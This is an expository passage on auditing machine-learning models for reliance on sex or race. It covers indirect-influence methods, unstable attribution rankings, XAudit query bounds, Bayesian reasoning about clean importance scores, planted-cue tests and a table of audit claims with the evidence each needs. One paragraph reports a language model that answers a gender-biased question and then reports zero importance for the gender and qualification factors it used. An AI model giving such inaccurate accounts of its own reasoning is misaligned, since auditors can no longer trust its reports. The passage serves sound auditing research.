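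The method also works with variables the model never received, such as race data the auditor obtained separately. But a feature can score zero even when the model uses it. In a second simulation, a model gave one feature a weight of 0.67, and the feature's importance vanished when $G$ contained a hidden variable, because the feature predicted the label only through that variable. König and colleagues warn that zeros are hard to interpret in general.

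In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) instead alter the other features just enough that none of them alone can predict the protected attribute, then measure how the model's predictions change. Suppose three women earn 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, and three men earn 30,000, 44,000 and 60,000. The method gives the lowest earner of each sex the midpoint of their two incomes, 25,000, and does the same for the other ranks. Both groups now earn 25,000, 37,000 and 50,000. Income no longer predicts sex, but it still distinguishes high earners from low earners within each sex.

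Adler and colleagues checked the method on artificial data with features A, B = 2A and C = −A. A decision tree trained on these data used only A. An earlier method that randomizes features gave B and C no influence, which is correct as a measure of reliance. When Adler and colleagues removed the information in B or C from all the features, including A, about 47% of the predictions changed.

On US census data, the earlier method found practically no direct influence of race or sex in a decision tree that predicts income. But when Adler and colleagues obscured sex, 13% of the tree's predictions changed, and when they obscured race, 8% changed. An auditor who used only the earlier method would have reported almost no influence for either. The 8% figure warrants some caution, because obscuring a column of random numbers in the artificial data also changed 4% of the predictions.

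The method alters one feature at a time, so Adler and colleagues cannot guarantee that it removes all influence. Suppose every woman in a data set owns either both a home and a car or neither, while every man owns exactly one of them. If half of each sex owns a home and half owns a car, neither field predicts sex by itself, so the method leaves both unchanged even though together they identify everyone's sex.

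A ranking of possible proxies can also depend on chance. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to a single model, stable when the bank retrains it, and complete, meaning that it orders all the features. In its credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio swap places as the top factor in about half of 20 retrained models. A survey of 77 public data sets found unstable rankings in 68%. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models reduces such reversals to below 1%, although features with equal effects then tie. However, the average describes the bank's training method, and the deployed model may depend much more on one of the tied features than on the other.

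Mase and colleagues propose a score that gives importance to race even when the model never received it. The score compares the model's prediction for a person with its predictions for groups of real people who are increasingly similar to that person. Zhu and Apley hold that a feature absent from the model should score zero. The two versions of Shapley values for body mass index differed in the same way. An audit report should state which kind of score it used.

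### What XAudit proves

Some explanations do let an auditor show that a model does not rely on a feature. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who can send inputs to a hidden model and receives an explanation with each answer. They call a feature sensitive if the model relies on it, and they count how many queries the auditor needs to determine whether a feature is sensitive.

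Without explanations, the auditor tries random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs gets different answers, the number of pairs needed to find one with probability $1-\delta$ is about

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

For one pair in a thousand and 95% confidence, this is about 3,000.

A single query can show that a linear model does not use a cue if the explanation it returns is a counterfactual, meaning the nearest input that gets the opposite answer. Suppose a bank's model computes three times income minus four times debt, gives sex a weight of zero, and approves anyone whose total is above a cut-off. The counterfactual changes income and debt in the ratio of 3 to −4 and leaves sex unchanged. If sex had even a tiny weight, the counterfactual would change it slightly. The proof therefore needs exact counterfactuals, in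 which sex can take fractional values that no real applicant has.

Anchors are less useful. An anchor is a range of inputs around a case within which the answer stays the same, such as "income above 40,000 and debt below 5,000". In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from it beyond the answer itself, and so needs about as many queries as it would take to learn the whole model without explanations. But in an experiment on census data, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half.

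For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path a case takes. The auditor checks whether the path tests sex and, if not, changes another value to explore a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, but the average was much lower in experiments with 1,000 runs per tree.

| Data set and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
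|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 12 levels | 552 | 18 | 9 | 299 |
| Credit default, 9 levels | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 levels | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, 15 levels | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

These averages measure how quickly an auditor can detect that a tree uses the feature, because all the trees used it. Showing that a tree does not use the feature takes longer, because the auditor has to see every branch. The method can also wrongly flag a feature, because it counts a feature as sensitive if any node tests it, even if both branches lead to the same answer.

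Exact counterfactuals and paths help because they rule out some of the models that the bank might have. A low importance score for sex rules out very few of them, because many models that rely on sex would also produce a low score for it. The score therefore cannot replace the queries.

The proofs assume that the company answers truthfully. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor could not detect a company that answered every query with a different model, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the model. If the answers are reliable but the explanations may not be, checking anchors can take more queries than testing random pairs, so the auditor should ignore the anchors.

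### How much a clean reading is worth

An importance score can still make reliance less likely, and planted cues let an auditor calculate by how much. Suppose tests on many models show that a score catches 70% of planted cues and raises a false alarm in 10% of models that do not use the cue. Suppose also that 20% of loan models use sex. Of 1,000 models, 200 use it, and the score misses 60 of them. Of the 800 that do not, 720 get a clean reading. The probability that a model with a clean reading uses sex is therefore

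$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{60}{780} = 7.7\%$$

A low score lowers the probability that a model uses sex as a cue from 20% to 7.7%, so about one in 13 models with a low score still uses it. If the score detected 95% of the models that use sex, it would miss only 10 of the 200, and the probability would fall to 10/730, or 1.4%.

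The result also depends on how common the problem is, which auditors rarely know.

| Models that use the cue | After a clean reading, 70% detection | After a clean reading, 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 5.3% |

A score that flags 10% of models whether or not they use the cue would leave all of these probabilities unchanged. Without tests on planted cues, an auditor does not know whether the score is any more informative than that.

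If a score catches all 59 cues that an auditor plants in independent tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in $n$ tests would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at $n = 59$, where it is 4.8%. If the score misses one cue, the auditor needs 93 tests to reach the same conclusion. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss. Each test should use a separately trained model, since tests of several cues in one model would not be independent. Training that many models is easy with small forests but takes a lot of computation with large networks.

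The bound covers only cues like those the auditor planted. One gradient method found a single planted word every time in a recurrent network, but did poorly when the word mattered only in the presence of another. An auditor who tested only single words could have seen fifty-nine successes without discovering this. Most planted cues are also stronger than natural ones and unrelated to the other features. An auditor can make the test more relevant by adding a yes/no column to the bank's own data, giving it the same correlations with the other fields as sex has, and varying the size of its effect.

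### Cheap scores as screening tools

A built-in score takes almost no extra work to get, so it can help an auditor decide what to test first. In the example with 70% detection, 220 of the 1,000 models would get a flag, and 140 of those, or 64%, would use the cue. A flag is a good reason to run a direct test, which can show with a single pair of applications whether the model uses the cue. A score can also draw attention to a cue that nobody had thought of, such as a patient number near the top of an importance chart.

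Low scores can stop an auditor from testing a cue. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes this problem with importance scores that language models report for their own answers. In one prompt, Helen had done badly on the math questions in a job interview and John had done well. Asked who was good at math, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John". Tests showed that its answer depended on both gender and qualifications, but it had reported zero importance for both. An audit that tests factors in proportion to their reported importance would rarely or never check gender here. The paper proposes giving every identity factor a minimum chance of being tested, whatever the model reports.

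The same rule works for charts of built-in scores. Suppose a model has 500 features and the auditor can test 50. The auditor could use 30 tests for all the prohibited attributes and the highest-scoring features, then pick the other 20 features at random from the remaining 470. A low-scoring shortcut has a 4% chance of being among those 20, but if the auditor repeats the draw every month, the chance of testing it at least once in a year is about 41%.

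Permutation scores need similar care when used to filter features. Hooker and Mentch trained a forest on hourly bicycle rentals, and its default permutation score ranked temperature as important. When they shuffled temperature and retrained the forest, temperature was quite unimportant. A filter based on the default score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which was more useful.

### The evidence that each claim needs

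Many audit reports could avoid false clearances by making narrower claims. The table lists common claims, from easiest to hardest to support, with the evidence each needs.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "Sex has a low importance score." | The score, with the name of the measure, the software version and the data |
| "The model relies on sex." | One pair of inputs that differ only in sex and get different outputs |
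| "Sex affects decisions about real applicants." | A pair like this in which both applications are plausible |
| "The score makes use of sex unlikely." | Detection and false-alarm rates from planted cues similar to sex, and an estimate of how many models use it |
| "The score misses fewer than 5% of such cues." | 59 planted cues of the same kind, in separate models, with no misses |
| "Switching sex changes the output for fewer than one applicant in 1,000." | About 3,000 random applicants from the population the bank serves, with no change in output |
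| "The new version relies on sex less than the old one." | The same pairs run through both versions |
| "The model never relies directly on the sex field." | Proof from the model's structure, such as a forest with no split on sex, or a check of every possible pair |
| "No single feature acts as a proxy for sex." | A test of how well each feature predicts sex, and of how the output changes when that information is removed |
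| "Sex has no indirect influence." | The same tests for combinations of features, with data on applicants' sex even if the model never received it |
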